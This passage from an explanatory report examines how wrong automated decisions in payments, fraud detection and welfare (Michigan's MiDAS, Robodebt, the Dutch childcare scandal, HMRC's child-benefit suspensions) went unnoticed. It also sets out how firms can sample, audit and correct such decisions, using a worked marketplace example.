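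Bank employees will have made many of these refusals, and the figures do not separate them from automated ones. Some of the refusals also concern frauds more than two years old. Most scam victims now get their money back without an ombudsman. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms reimbursed 88% of the money lost in claims covered by Britain's mandatory refund scheme between October 2024 and March 2026. None of these overturn rates measures the error rate for all decisions, because people choose which ones to dispute.

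The Financial Ombudsman Service and Appeals Centre Europe use "uphold" in opposite ways, which can confuse anyone comparing their figures. The ombudsman upholds a case when it finds for the customer, as the Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* makes clear, whereas Appeals Centre Europe upholds a decision when it finds for the platform.

### Who should lose when the record is silent

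Appeals Centre Europe gives platforms 30 days to send the disputed content. If nothing arrives, it may rule in the user's favour by default. Google supplied two of the more than 850 items it was asked for between October 2025 and September 2026. Platforms sometimes reply that they cannot locate the content, even when the user has provided everything they agreed they would need. Hughes told Courthouse News that they often cite "operational limitations". YouTube, which Google owns, objected in October 2025 that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. That objection may have merit, but a user who wants her own account back could consent to the sharing.

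The argument for ruling against the firm when evidence is missing is that the firm alone decides what to record and keep. If missing evidence helped the firm, its easiest defence would be to store very little. Payment law already puts the burden of proof on the firm when a customer denies making a payment. In the United States, a bank must prove that a consumer authorised a transfer if it wants her to bear the loss. EU law requires the payment provider to prove that the payment was authenticated and correctly recorded, and a log showing that someone used the customer's card is not necessarily enough.

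But a default can hurt someone who took no part in the dispute. In the Centre's previous reporting period, about 1,100 default decisions concerned posts that a platform had left up. Each one favoured the person who complained over the person who had written the post, though no one had read the post for the review. If the user's link still works, the Centre can avoid this by judging the post itself. Similarly, in the invented payout case, if the device list were lost and a thief had sent the complaint, a default in the complainant's favour would give the thief the real seller's money.

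The marketplace can weigh the two risks with what evidence remains. Let p be the probability that the complainant is the real seller, R the loss if the money goes to a thief, and H the loss if the real seller never gets it. Releasing the money does less harm on average if

p > R / (R + H).

Suppose R is €1,840 and H is €300 higher, at €2,140, because the seller would also owe late fees. The marketplace should then release the money if p exceeds 0.46. Paying only into the bank account she has used since August 2025 makes theft much harder. If that cuts the expected loss R to €200, the threshold falls to 0.09. So even with the device list gone, the marketplace could almost always find a safe way to pay her.

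The choice is easier for other effects. The firm should remove a fraud marker that it can no longer support with evidence, without requiring proof of innocence. If the firm lost a record that it should still have had, it should also compensate the seller for the delay, because doing so puts no third party at risk. Reopening an account that may belong to a criminal could put others at risk, so the firm should be able to insist on a new identity check first.

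Why the record is missing also matters. The marketplace told the seller that she could dispute the hold until 3 March 2027, and it keeps the device list until that day. If the list disappears in June 2026, the marketplace should bear the consequences. If she first complains in 2028, the marketplace will have deleted the list on schedule to protect her privacy, and treating the deletion as evidence against it would be unfair. A firm that sets a short deadline mainly to get rid of the evidence should not be able to use the schedule as an excuse.

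A user who wins by default may still get no remedy. Appeals Centre Europe says it is unclear how far platforms carry out its decisions. Every week it hears from frustrated users, many of whose accounts are still closed despite a decision in their favour.

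## How large numbers of wrong decisions went unnoticed

The seller in the hypothetical payout case got her money because she recognised her laptop and wrote back. The same fault in the device service will have made F-12 hold other payouts, and many of those sellers may have waited, given up or never understood what had happened. Authorities in Michigan, Australia, the Netherlands and Britain have made thousands of mistakes of this kind, and courts, auditors and inquiries later worked out how they happened.

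None of the four used a modern AI agent. Michigan, Australia and Britain relied on fixed rules and data matching, and in the Netherlands officials made many of the decisions themselves. These examples therefore can't be used to estimate how often a language model misjudges a case, but agents' mistakes can stay hidden in the same ways.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to detect and punish benefit fraud. *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. MiDAS compared claims with employers' wage reports and sent the claimant a questionnaire if the two did not match. Although it could not assess intent, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud if the claimant did not reply within 10 days, or 14 by post. Some multiple-choice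 answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also said she had not meant to mislead anyone.

One fault in MiDAS was that it spread an employee's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, as the court explained in another opinion. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first six weeks, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income for the other seven, MiDAS would assign her $500 in each of the 13 weeks, and her seven truthful reports would look false. Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued, had supposedly earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks. The agency demanded $4,706 from her, plus a penalty of $18,824.

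The agency could have found the problem in its own records. MiDAS logged who moved a case from one stage to the next, and entered "batch" if the program did it. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, but the log showed "batch" for the steps that decided and closed her cases. Those steps took seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency could have counted such entries at any time to see how many people it had accused of fraud without an employee making the decision.

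Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The director switched off the automated findings around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. In November, the US Department of Labor formally concluded that the automated findings had violated federal regulations.

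The agency then reviewed its fraud cases from the whole period, which concerned 49,910 people. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), nobody had appealed in 62,784 of the cases:

| Who made the original finding | Cases without an appeal | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
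| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The reversals totaled about 44,000, or 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. Appeals had resolved another 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. The agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million, and in 2022 the state spent another $20 million to settle a class action, according to Bridge Michigan.

Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. They often did owe the money, even though the fraud accusations and penalties were unjustified. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) shows that the higher error rate of 93% cited in many accounts comes from an earlier review that covered only some of the flagged cases.

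In 2023, a federal appeals court granted two supervisors immunity from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs, who had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money. The ruling, reproduced in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, did not decide whether the agency's forms were constitutional.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's Department of Human Services made a similar mistake with averaged income. Its Robodebt scheme aimed to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the country's financial regulator, APRA. The scheme compared the income people had reported with averages based on tax office figures. People with irregular work could appear to have reported too little, and might have to show what they had earned in particular weeks several years earlier.

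*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a public inquiry, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued around 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

People noticed the fault in Robodebt early. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019. During that time, tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous decisions, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government lost those individual cases but continued to use the method against everyone else.

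A court ruled Robodebt unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed in 2020 to settle for A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily (2023). The government also reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

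### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded that they repay their benefits in full, often tens of thousands of euros. Under the rules, a missing signature or an undeclared change in income could require a parent to repay everything. The law had no hardship clause for cases where this was plainly unreasonable.

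The authority also relied on bad evidence. A special team investigated childminding agencies it suspected of helping parents to cheat, and often assumed, without supporting figures, that 80% of an agency's clients were fraudsters. Visits to sixteen childminders at an agency in Eindhoven produced no evidence of fraud. Even so, in April 2014 the authority classed 317 of the agency's clients as fraudsters, almost all of whom had dual citizenship.

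An official who handled parents' objections between 2014 and 2016 repeatedly told his supervisor that the authority was treating them unfairly. An in-house lawyer reported unlawful conduct in 2017, and the National Ombudsman criticised the Eindhoven case publicly that August. The policy continued anyway, and the wider public learned of the scandal only when journalists reported on it in September 2018.

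Many parents appealed without success because the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, agreed that the law required full repayment. The court reversed its position in October 2019, and parents became entitled to the money recovered from them and to compensation decided case by case. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

### British child benefit and missing return flights

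In August 2025, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, began using travel data to find people who still received child benefit after moving abroad. The Home Office matched benefit records with airline passenger data and reported parents who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. HMRC suspended their payments at once and asked them to prove that they lived in Britain.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that airlines submit passenger details before departure, so a cancelled trip could wrongly count as a departure. The system also missed the return of parents who flew out and came back by ferry, through the Channel Tunnel or across the Irish land border. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a family who had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023, could not go because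 of a serious illness, and received a letter from HMRC two years later.

HMRC knew that the data were unreliable on their own. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked for evidence of a UK job in payroll tax records, which removed 527 of 4,183 matches. Those staff were unavailable for the full rollout, so HMRC hired temporary workers and moved the check to the end of the process because it required too much judgement for them. Staff agreed this change at a workshop, without a formal risk assessment. The travel data also went back five years instead of the pilot's 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

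By the end of October, HMRC had suspended child benefit payments to 23,794 claimants. The first warnings came from parents, who made 403 calls in the week of 22 September and 2,156 in the week of 13 October. Journalists and members of parliament then took up the issue. The number of formal complaints about child benefit did not rise. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, but in the week of 20 October it opened 5,240 new enquiries, more than in any other week.

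HMRC reinstated and backdated the payments of parents it found eligible. By April 2026 it had also paid £3,200 in compensation, shared among 51 people. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave parliament these rounded figures on how the cases ended:

| Position in | Cases closed | Parents found eligible | Share eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 81% |
| December 2025 | 13,800 | 12,800 | 92% |
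| January 2026 | 18,100 | 13,100 | 73% |
| February 2026 | 23,300 | 13,700 | 59% |
| July 2026 | 23,700 | 14,400 | 61% |

Among the cases closed by December, 92% of the suspensions were wrong. The rate later fell to about 61% because HMRC had cleared eligible parents quickly and took longer to confirm that others were ineligible.

Even the later figure is uncertain, because HMRC stopped the benefits of people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible. It also began accepting confirmation by telephone without documents, which probably led it to count some ineligible parents as eligible. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) adds that HMRC had to correct its earlier figures because of recording errors.

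### How the mistakes stayed hidden

Each decision was small enough to look harmless. Child benefit for a first child is £27.05 a week, and HMRC predicted that eligible parents would face only a small extra administrative burden. That may be true of one letter, but HMRC had not planned for more than 14,000 eligible families losing their payments while they gathered evidence.

Placing the burden of proof on claimants also made the systems look more accurate than they were. In Michigan, a claimant who never saw the questionnaire was judged to have committed fraud by default, so notices sent to wrong addresses could add to the number of frauds the system appeared to have caught. The agency sent Mendyk's notices to an old address, and several came back undelivered, but it still took her tax refunds and part of her wages.

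People who did receive a letter could not always tell what they had to answer. The Michigan questionnaire did not set out the facts behind the suspicion or warn that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud. The agency's consultants had recommended clearer wording. The agency's later notices explained why it thought it had overpaid someone, but not why it thought the person had acted deliberately. For trips to most European countries, HMRC sent parents an untested 14-page letter with over 70 questions.

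When few people appeal, a low number of reversals can hide a high error rate. If e is the share of decisions that are wrong, a the share of those that people dispute, and reviewers correct every one, then the share of all decisions reversed is

e × a.

Suppose the invented marketplace held 2,000 payouts under F-12 in a month and 600 of the holds were wrong. If 7% of the wrongly held sellers complained, reviewers would reverse 42 holds, or 2.1% of the total. A manager could conclude from that reversal rate that about 98% of the holds were correct, when only 70% were.

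HMRC's managers measured how many ineligible claims they found and how much money they saved, but had no targets for how eligible parents fared. The pilot had suggested savings of £366 million over five years, about £14 for every pound spent. In Michigan, the consultants wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they considered it too punitive, though in hindsight that reluctance was one of the agency's better safeguards.

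Employees took part in many of these decisions, but even careful employees could do their work without seeing evidence of the errors. HMRC maintains that its staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment. But the staff worked from a list of people already marked as absent based on travel data, and without the payroll check they had little evidence that could contradict it. Michigan's examiners applied the same decision rules as MiDAS, so they would have reached the same wrong result even without the tendency to defer to machines.

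### What automation makes easier to correct

Human caseworkers make serious mistakes too. Michigan's review reversed 44% of the findings in which an investigator was involved, much lower than 85%, although the investigators may have received different kinds of cases. In the Netherlands, officials, not a computer, assumed that most of an agency's clients were cheats. A caseworker's prejudice or bad habit may also leave no trace except a series of refusals that each look reasonable.

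When software repeats a mistake many times, a firm can find the affected cases and correct them together. HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check at the end of October 2025 and by mid-November had used the results to reinstate 5,327 payments automatically. Australia could cancel all its averaged debts because they had a common cause. Compensation for Dutch parents, however, had to be worked out one family at a time.

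Automated checks can also be useful once their obvious faults are fixed. In HMRC's pilot, 61% of the people investigated were ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks. HMRC restored the payroll check when it restarted the programme in March 2026, and now gives parents a month to reply before suspending payments. Almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July involved ineligible claimants. The National Audit Office encouraged HMRC to keep trying such methods while controlling the risks better.

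Correcting decisions in bulk depends on searchable records. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long it took on average to reinstate a payment. It also could not tell them how many parents had received the 14-page letter, because it could not easily extract the data. MiDAS's records were better in one respect, since "batch" entries distinguished the program's work from that of staff, but these entries were useful only once someone read them.

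### What changes when an agent decides

An agent can make wrong decisions faster than critics of any of these systems could collect them. Starling's agent takes up to 17 seconds to handle a money-laundering alert. At that speed, a single agent handling alerts one after another would complete about 5,000 a day, nearly as many as the cases HMRC opened in its busiest week. HMRC took two to four weeks to respond to the problems, and in that time such an agent could make 70,000 to 140,000 decisions.

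Agents might also avoid some of the old mistakes. HMRC dropped the payroll check because temporary staff lacked the judgement to interpret the records, which a capable agent might have been able to do. An agent might have noticed that hardly anyone with irregular hours earns exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks. A fixed program could do either of these things only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

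An agent that interprets rules written in prose can make mistakes that are harder to correct as a group. Everyone who ignored a MiDAS questionnaire got the same finding for the same reason, so the state could identify them all. If an agent misreads a refund policy in one case in ten, and differently each time, no single search will find all the customers it wrongly refused. Recording the exact clause and the facts behind each refusal would at least let a reviewer group similar cases.

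The greatest difference may be who chooses the cases that people see. Firms often want an agent to handle routine cases and escalate unusual ones to a person, which works only if the agent recognises the unusual ones. Tests from 2026 give some reason to doubt that agents can do this reliably. The language models in Huyut's sanctions test and the fraud-investigation agent tested on PaySim could all escalate cases, but they cleared some that they should have escalated. The agents in *HANDBOOK.md* often failed on approvals and stop conditions.

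These tests differ too much to yield a general error rate for escalation. A firm can always make an agent more cautious, for instance by requiring escalation of every payout above a fixed amount, regardless of the agent's assessment. This gives people more cases to review, and they may skim through hundreds of harmless ones and miss the one that matters.

Escalating unusual cases would not necessarily have helped the seller, because her case seemed to fit F-12 exactly and the agent had no reason to treat the hold as unusual. If the agent had escalated 50 of that month's 2,000 holds and the reviewer had agreed with all 50, the marketplace might have concluded that the agent made no mistakes, even though all 600 wrong holds were among the 1,950 that nobody had reviewed. A person has to check some of the cases the agent considered routine to find such errors.

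## Auditing undisputed decisions and correcting faulty rules

To find wrong decisions that nobody disputed, a firm has to check decisions it has no particular reason to doubt. Suppose rule F-12 at the invented marketplace produced 12,000 holds in the first quarter of 2026. Sellers disputed 240 of them, and reviewers reversed 150.

The overturn rate is 150/240, or 62.5%. That rate is a poor guide to the other 11,760 holds, because sellers with a good case are probably more likely to complain. The 150 reversals are 1.25% of all holds, which is only a minimum for the error rate. To estimate the actual rate, the marketplace needs to review a random sample of holds.

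### Estimating the error rate

The marketplace draws 300 of the 12,000 holds at random, and reviewers find that 27 of them were wrong. The error rate in the sample, p, is 27/300, or 9%. Another draw of 300 would have given a slightly different figure, so the estimate needs a margin. The usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the size of the sample. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true rate. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Here the standard error is 0.0165, so the interval is 9% plus or minus 3.2 points, or about 5.8% to 12.2%.

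An error rate of 9% across all 12,000 holds means about 1,080 were wrong, with an interval of about 690 to 1,470. Disputes uncovered 150 of these, or about one in seven. If reviewers decided all 240 disputes correctly, the remaining 930 wrong holds are among the 11,760 undisputed ones, which therefore have an error rate of 7.9%.

The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the sample size. A sample of 300 would give about the same margin even if F-12 had produced a million holds. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, so 1,200 cases would give 9% plus or minus 1.6 points. If each case takes 20 minutes, reviewing them would take 400 hours instead of 100.

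The interval accounts only for chance in which holds were sampled. If reviewers overlook a third of the wrong holds, the true rate is about 13.5%, which is outside the interval. They would overlook nearly all of them if they only replayed F-12 and skipped comparing the device keys with the account history, a check the reviewer made for the seller's laptop. A second reviewer can recheck part of the sample to estimate how often the first one misses a wrong hold.

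Reviewers will be unable to decide some cases from the records. If there were another 15 such cases among the 300, the share of wrong holds in the sample would be between 9% and 14%, and the marketplace should report both figures.

Someone outside the agent's team should draw the sample from the payment ledger, because the agent's own log may be incomplete.

### Clean samples and rare rules

If reviewers had found no wrong holds in the sample, the formula above would give an interval of zero plus or minus zero, which is absurd. The marketplace can instead ask how high the error rate could be and still leave a 5% chance of a clean sample. Each hold is correct with probability 1 − p, so the answer solves

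(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A sample of 300 with no errors therefore supports an error rate below about 1%, which would still allow 120 wrong holds in the quarter. If a sample of 30 has no errors, the rate could still be almost 10%.

Rules that seldom fire need separate samples. Suppose F-31, the rule on changed bank details, produced only 60 further holds in the quarter. A random sample of 300 from all 12,060 holds would contain one or two of them. Even if all 60 were wrong, the overall error rate would rise by less than half a percentage point. The marketplace should check all 60.

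The combined error rate should be the total number of wrong holds divided by the total number of holds, not the average of the two groups' rates. Suppose 12 of the 60 holds in the smaller group were wrong, a rate of 20%, and an estimated 1,080 of the 12,000 in the larger group were wrong, a rate of 9%. The combined rate would be 1,092 out of 12,060, or about 9.1%, while averaging the two rates would give 14.5%.

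### Checking what the agent cleared

The only errors a sample of holds can contain are false positives. Banks such as Valley and Starling also use agents to clear alerts, so they have to sample the clearances too and have people reinvestigate them without seeing the agent's verdict.

Errors of this kind may be so rare that a random sample misses them. In the card data used in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), only about 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent. If an agent wrongly cleared 0.2% of its alerts, more than half of random samples of 300 would contain no errors. An error-free sample would need about 1,500 cases to show that the error rate was below 0.2%.

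A bank can add planted cases to its random sample, using Huyut's synthetic customers as a model. If the bank puts 200 such alerts in the agent's queue and the agent clears none, it probably misses fewer than 1.5% of cases like these. The test doesn't measure how often the agent misses disguises that nobody thought to include. The planted alerts must not be able to trigger a real payment.

Some wrong clearances also come to light later. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), a study of how models distort their own training data, points out that a transaction classed as legitimate eventually either turns out to be fraud or doesn't. With stolen cards, the bank finds out because the cardholder notices, though the report can take weeks. Money laundering and sanctions violations may have no victim to report them, so for those alerts the second investigation may be the only evidence the bank ever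 gets.

### The missing outcome of a blocked payment

Reviewers can usually check whether F-12 counted the devices correctly. It is harder to find out whether the person requesting the money was a thief, because a payment that is never sent can't lead to a reported theft. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem based on work at the travel site Booking.com. Once software blocks a transaction, the firm has only a suspicion of fraud and can't treat it as confirmed.

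Many firms label held payouts as theft anyway when they train the next model. Suppose a scoring model gives logins at 3 a.m. a high risk score, and the marketplace holds every payout that follows one. If it labels all of those payouts as theft, the next model will rate such logins as even riskier, although every one of the sellers may have been honest. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* simulated this cycle and concluded that a firm has to deal with the missing outcomes before it can be sure that its system treats groups fairly.

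Unlike a shop that declines a card payment, a marketplace that holds a payout still has the money, so it can pick held payouts at random and ask those sellers to confirm their identity through a second channel, such as a video call. Most honest sellers will do this and most thieves will not, but a seller's failure to reply is only weak evidence of fraud, as it was with the British parents who did not reply about their child benefit.

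### Letting a random share through

The more direct remedy is to let a small random share of suspicious payments go ahead and see what happens. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* explains how the payments company Stripe can evaluate a fraud model correctly by adding randomness to live decisions, which also yields unbiased data for training the next model. Tax and colleagues report that e-commerce firms commonly keep a control group by always approving a certain percentage of transactions.

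The share need not be the same for every payment. Suppose the marketplace used its scoring model in place of F-12, and 10,000 payouts in a year scored above the threshold for a hold. It lets some of them through and waits to hear which were thefts:

| Payout | Above the threshold | Chance of release | Released | Thefts among them | Estimated thefts in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to €500 | 6,000 | 1 in 50 | 120 | 24 | 24 × 50 = 1,200 |
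| €500 to €2,000 | 4,000 | 1 in 200 | 20 | 8 | 8 × 200 = 1,600 |

Inverse propensity weighting multiplies each theft by one divided by the payout's chance of release. This gives an estimate of 2,800 thefts, or 28%, so 72% of the payouts above the threshold belonged to honest sellers. The unweighted rate, 32 thefts in 140 releases, is only 23% because small payouts are over-represented among the releases. The decision record therefore has to store the chance of release, as well as that the model would have held the payout.

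If the stolen payouts average €300 in the first group and €1,200 in the second, the test costs €16,800. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 18% to 38%, and most of that uncertainty comes from having released only 20 of the larger payouts. The test is worth paying for only if the marketplace would act on the result, for example by changing its threshold if it learned that most of its holds hit honest sellers.

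The most serious objection to this method is that the marketplace knowingly lets some thefts succeed, and the victims are sellers who never agreed to take part. The marketplace can answer this only partly, by covering every loss itself and excluding payouts where it has specific evidence of theft. Where the law forbids the payment, as with people on sanctions lists, it should not use the method at all and has to rely on planted cases instead.

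Thieves might also exploit the test. If each payout had a 1 in 50 chance of release, a gang that requested 500 small payouts from stolen accounts would get about ten through. The marketplace can limit test releases to one per bank account or device, but a well-equipped gang will have many of both.

*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* objects that choosing every case to check at random is impractical in a live system. Investigators can contact only a few cardholders a day, and if they chose them at random, nearly all would be honest. This is a good reason to keep most checks on the riskiest cases, but it does not rule out choosing a small share at random.

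Insurers usually investigate the most suspicious claims, and can learn the wrong signs of fraud by doing so. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes a compromise in which an insurer chooses each claim with a probability proportional to its predicted risk. A claim with a predicted risk of 40% would be four times as likely to be investigated as one with 10%, but the second could still be chosen. Tax and colleagues describe similar schemes for approving payments, which favour those where a mistake would cost little or the model's prediction is uncertain. These schemes cost less than a uniform control group, but they provide little evidence about large payments that the model rates as very likely to be fraudulent.

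### Warning signs for each rule

Samples take time, so a firm should also watch how each rule behaves from day to day. Four signs are cheap to compute from decision records:

| Warning sign | What may be wrong | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The rule suddenly fires on a larger or smaller share of cases | A software change has altered one of its inputs | A fault that was there from the rule's first day, or two changes that cancel out |
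| The rule fires much more often for one group | An input misreads that group's devices, names or documents | Harm to groups the firm has no data on, or equal firing rates with unequal error rates |
| Nobody ever disputes the rule | Its notices do not arrive, or explain too little | A bad rule that draws a handful of disputes |
| Reviewers always agree with the agent | They approve without checking | Reviewers who disagree now and then, but on the wrong cases |

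Each sign can also appear when a rule is sound. A wave of real thefts makes F-12 fire more often, and a rule that nobody disputes may be right. A firm can use the signs to choose where to sample next, but it has to review that sample to determine whether the rule is faulty.

The first sign fits the browser-update fault best. Tax and colleagues observe that changes to a firm's own site alter customers' behaviour suddenly, whereas fraudsters tend to change their methods gradually. They expect false positives to spike with every code release if a firm sends all unusual behaviour to its investigators. A new browser version has much the same effect on a service that recognises devices by their browsers. The marketplace could mark major browser releases on the chart of F-12's firing rate and look for jumps just after them.

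A jump can be hard to see in the total, because firms often test a change on some of their users first and a browser update may reach people over several days. Splitting the data makes the jump easier to see. If payouts from sellers whose browser changed in the past day were 5% of all payouts but 12% of F-12's holds, that would be a reason to open a few of those cases. A Stripe guide for customers describes a similar invented case in which declines rise steadily for one card brand and no promotion or other event explains it.

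A falling rate is also worth checking. Tax and colleagues note that rules can become ineffective soon after investigators write them, because fraudsters adapt. But fraudsters also sometimes retry old methods, so deleting every rule that rarely triggers may let those methods succeed again.

Groups are hard to compare because online platforms often don't ask about race or sex, and fraudsters can fake attributes such as their country. Where the marketplace does know the group, it should compare how often a rule fires and, using random samples, how often it is wrong. F-12 might hold 2% of payouts in each of two countries, but 5% of those holds might be wrong in one country and 25% in the other.

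When reviewers always agree with the agent, the agent may be very good, or the reviewers may not be checking its decisions carefully. Planted errors, suggested earlier for disputes, can show which is true, and so can the time each reviewer spends on a case.

A firm that tests many rules will get some alarms by chance. If it tests 200 rules every week and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, it will get about ten false alarms a week. It needs a stricter limit, or its staff will learn to ignore the alarms.

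### Finding and correcting every affected decision

The seller's dispute revealed the browser-update fault in version 5.2 of the device service, and the random sample lets the marketplace estimate how many wrong holds the fault caused. If it caused 24 of the 27 wrong holds in the sample, the marketplace should expect about 960 such holds in the quarter. The other three would have different causes, which the marketplace would need to investigate separately.

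The marketplace first has to stop the harm. Switching off F-12 would let thieves through, so an employee checks the device keys behind each new hold until the repair is ready. On 20 April, the marketplace installs version 5.3, which looks up a device's key before its fingerprint.

The marketplace next has to find every decision that used the faulty input. Version 5.2 was in use for the whole quarter and until 20 April. A search for F-12 version 7 alone would miss the holds that version 8 placed in April on the same bad counts, so the marketplace has to search by the source of the count as well as by the rule. The search should include any other rule that uses the count. This fault could only raise the count, so it cannot have caused F-12 to release a payout it should have held. If the fault had lowered the count, F-12 would have released such payouts, and the search would have to cover releases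 too.

The marketplace replays each decision with the rule version that applied at the time and changes only the count. If an agent had decided from the prose of F-12, replay would be unreliable and people would have to decide the cases again. With a rule engine, the invented results might be:

| Result with the corrected count | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| F-12 still requires a hold | 10,990 | 2,700 |
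| F-12 does not apply, but F-31 does | 30 | 10 |
| No rule requires a hold | 940 | 280 |
| Device list lost, so undecidable | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 12,000 | 3,000 |

The search found 970 holds from the quarter in which F-12 was wrong, close to the 960 the marketplace had estimated from its sample. If it had found only 300, it would probably have missed some, such as those recorded under another name for the device service.

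F-31 would have held the payouts in the second row anyway, but for only 48 hours. If F-12 held them longer, those sellers also faced an unnecessary delay.

Suppose that of the 940 sellers in the third row, 130 had already won a dispute, 798 had never complained, and 12 had complained and lost, perhaps because a reviewer trusted the recorded count. The marketplace should therefore include closed disputes in its search and reopen those 12 disputes.

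The marketplace should release any money it still holds at once and reverse the other effects of each hold, as it did for the first seller. Then it writes to everyone affected:

> On 11 February 2026 we held your payout of €1,310 by mistake. Our software counted a device you had already used as a new one. We have now paid you the full amount, plus €25 for the delay. You do not need to do anything. If the delay cost you more than €25, you can tell us how much and we will look at it.

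The €25 is a flat payment because interest alone would be too little. At 8% a year, the first seller would get €16.53 for 41 days without her €1,840, but a missed bill could have cost her far more. A flat payment also reaches people who would never file a claim, and the last sentence of the message lets sellers with larger losses ask for more. The marketplace should pay the flat sum in the 50 undecidable cases too, but confirm those sellers' identities before it releases any money.

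A firm may hesitate to write to hundreds of people who have not complained, because doing so admits a fault and invites claims. Some recipients may also be thieves with a copied device key, so the marketplace should pay only into long-established bank accounts. The cost of the claims is harder to avoid, but sellers are already bearing that cost.

Someone outside the team that made the repair should check the work. An auditor could draw 300 of the 10,990 holds that the replay confirmed and compare the devices with the account histories. If all 300 are right, probably fewer than about 110 of the confirmed holds are wrong.

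Finally, the marketplace records the change, so that a later reviewer can tell which decisions came before it:

```
change:      C-077, live 2026-04-20, approved by head of payments risk
fault:       device service 5.2 counts a known device as new
             after a browser update
why missed:  no test for browser updates; F-12 firing rate
             not compared with browser releases
repair:      device service 5.3 checks key before fingerprint
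new test:    known key + new fingerprint must return "known device"
searched:    F-12 v7 and v8, count from device service 5.2
checked:     15,000 holds, list L-31
corrected:   1,220 holds wrong, 40 too long, 50 undecidable
verified by: internal audit, sample of 300
```

The "why missed" line matters because repairing the device service alone would leave the marketplace just as slow to notice the next fault. The entry also has to name the new version of the device service, since the repair did not change F-12's version number. The marketplace keeps the device lists for a year, so it had to finish the replay within that time.

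### Duties to look for causes and pay redress

Britain's FCA requires the financial firms it regulates to look for the common causes of complaints, consider whether those causes affect other products or processes, and correct them where reasonable. Under its guidance, a firm that finds a recurring problem should also consider redress for affected customers who did not complain. These requirements start from complaints, but a rule like F-12 can produce a thousand wrong decisions and few complaints. The guidance also covers problems that a firm finds by other means, so it would apply to those found by auditing a random sample of decisions.

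The latest US guidance on redress after an AI failure is a framework that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued on 4 November 2026. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the framework, using federal agencies' current name for AI. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that, for customer redress, the framework suggests that a bank identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent verify that the work is complete. These steps closely match those used to correct the F-12 holds. But the framework is a resource for bank examiners and creates no duties, so a customer can't use it to demand redress.

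### Supervisory guidance on testing models in banks

The main US guidance on testing banks' models changed in April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It replaced a 2011 letter that banks had been following and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

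The guidance describes two kinds of test for after a model goes live. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or data change. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. These expectations also cover models bought from vendors.

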